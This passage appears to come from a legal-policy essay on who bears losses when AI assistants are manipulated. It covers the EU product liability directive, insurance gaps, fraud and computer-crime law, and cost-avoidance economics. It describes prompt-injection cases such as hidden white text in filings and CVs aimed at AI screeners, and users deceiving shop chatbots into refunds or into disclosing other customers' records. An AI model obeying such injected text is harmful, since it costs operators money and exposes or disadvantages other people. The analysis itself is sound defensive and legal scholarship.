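| A defect leads to a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

Where the directive does apply, manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract or reduce it on the grounds that an outsider exploited the weakness. A court may reduce it if the victim was also at fault. If the claim is plausible, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

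EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Baird (2026) notes that a correction to the text made the directive apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. Older products remain under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Replacing the model inside an assistant might qualify if it creates a new hazard. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having passed their national laws, with drafts in twelve other countries. Until a country passes its law, people there cannot rely on the directive itself to sue private companies.

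Contracts often determine who bears the financial losses that the directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison works for physical injury, but product law would not compensate someone for a loss such as a missed job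 interview, whether a charger or an AI system caused it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

### Insurance

Operators' insurance may not cover these losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Even without the exclusions, those policies only cover claims by other people, so they would not pay for the shop's undeserved refunds.

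Crime insurance is a closer fit, but it often excludes or limits losses where the business willingly handed over money after being deceived. An insurer could apply the same terms to a refund issued by a shop's assistant. Before giving an assistant access to payments, an operator should ask its insurer to state in writing whether such losses are covered. An uninsured operator has more reason to prevent losses, but a small company may be unable to pay victims.

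### Penalties for the manipulator

Courts can punish hidden text most easily, because they know who filed the document and can act on the attempt alone. The Brazilian and Connecticut sanctions did not depend on any AI following the hidden instructions. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, the Connecticut judge compared the hidden text to an improper ex parte communication, meaning an attempt to influence the court without the other side's knowledge. That comparison explains why the text was wrong even though the court used no AI.

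Schools can fail or expel a student, and employers can reject an applicant or later dismiss an employee. False qualifications can have consequences years later. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order for about £97,000 against a hospice chief executive who had lied about his degrees and experience. The same reasoning would apply equally to a lie hidden in white text, but a school or employer has to show that the person knew about the hidden text.

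Lying to a chatbot for money can be a crime. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement, although lawyers once doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine. A customer who invents a manager's approval to get a refund could therefore commit fraud, even if no employee reads the message.

It is less clear whether persuading a chatbot counts as unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for money had not broken the federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The court asked whether he was allowed to access the information at all, but did not decide whether a written policy can limit access or only a technical barrier can.

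Suppose a shop's assistant can open every customer's records, and only its system prompt forbids showing them to strangers. A user who talks it into revealing someone else's order could argue that there was no technical barrier and that the shop's own software sent the data. A prosecutor would reply that the records were never open to that user, even though the assistant could open them. The prosecutor's argument seems better when the user knew that the data belonged to someone else. It is much weaker against someone who got a chatbot to write free code. The Instagram attackers could hardly make either of the user's arguments, since they entered other people's accounts.

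A broad reading of these laws would also threaten researchers who report flaws. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

For small refunds, the threat of prosecution does little to deter manipulation. If one attempt in 100,000 led to a $5,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be five cents per attempt, while a message with a 0.5% chance of winning a $40 refund is worth 20 cents. The risk of losing a store account is a much better deterrent, since it cost $1 per message in the earlier example.

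### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm. Hinojosa applies a similar idea to chatbots and concludes that the business should pay, because it chooses to deploy the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it.

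This is convincing for losses that depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. Only the shop can set its refund cap or check its order records, and a date check costs very little. The developer cannot know that the shop's limit is thirty days. Hinojosa also answers the objection that liability will discourage innovation by arguing that a business should not save money by shifting the cost of errors onto consumers.

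Vendors are often better placed than small operators to prevent manipulation. Suppose 5,000 small employers use the same screener. If each spent $1,000 testing it for hidden text, they would spend $5 million in total, and most could not fix the flaws they found. If the vendor spent $100,000 to make the screener read only visible text, that would be $20 per employer. Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant already does this by reading imported documents from an image of the page. A vendor that sells a screener without such protection should bear the resulting losses, and a liability cap of one year's fees should not apply. The screener's price would rise, but by less than the employers would otherwise spend.

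The manipulating user can prevent the loss more easily than anyone else, by not lying, so between the user and the operator, the user should pay. If operators had to honour every promise that customers extracted by deceit, customers would have more reason to deceive them. But many users are anonymous or cannot pay, so the law cannot rely on their liability to protect anyone else.

An operator should therefore be able to recover its losses from a dishonest user, but it should not be able to use that user's guilt to reduce what it pays an innocent victim. The EU directive follows this principle for the harms it covers, while California follows it only in part. Suppose a hijacking causes $500 of financial loss and $1,000 of distress, and a jury puts 20% of the blame on a careless operator and 80% on a hijacker nobody can find. If the claim succeeds, the operator owes all of the financial loss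 but only 20% of the distress, so the victim gets $700 of the $1,500.

Calabresi's approach also requires victims to know that they have lost something, and outranked applicants usually don't. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation works better than liability when those responsible are unlikely to be sued. Hiring and grading fit that description. Because the AI Act's duties have been postponed, an employer in the EU can, until December 2027, buy a screener that no one has tested against hidden text. In hiring and grading, the postponement therefore matters more than any gap in the law of damages.
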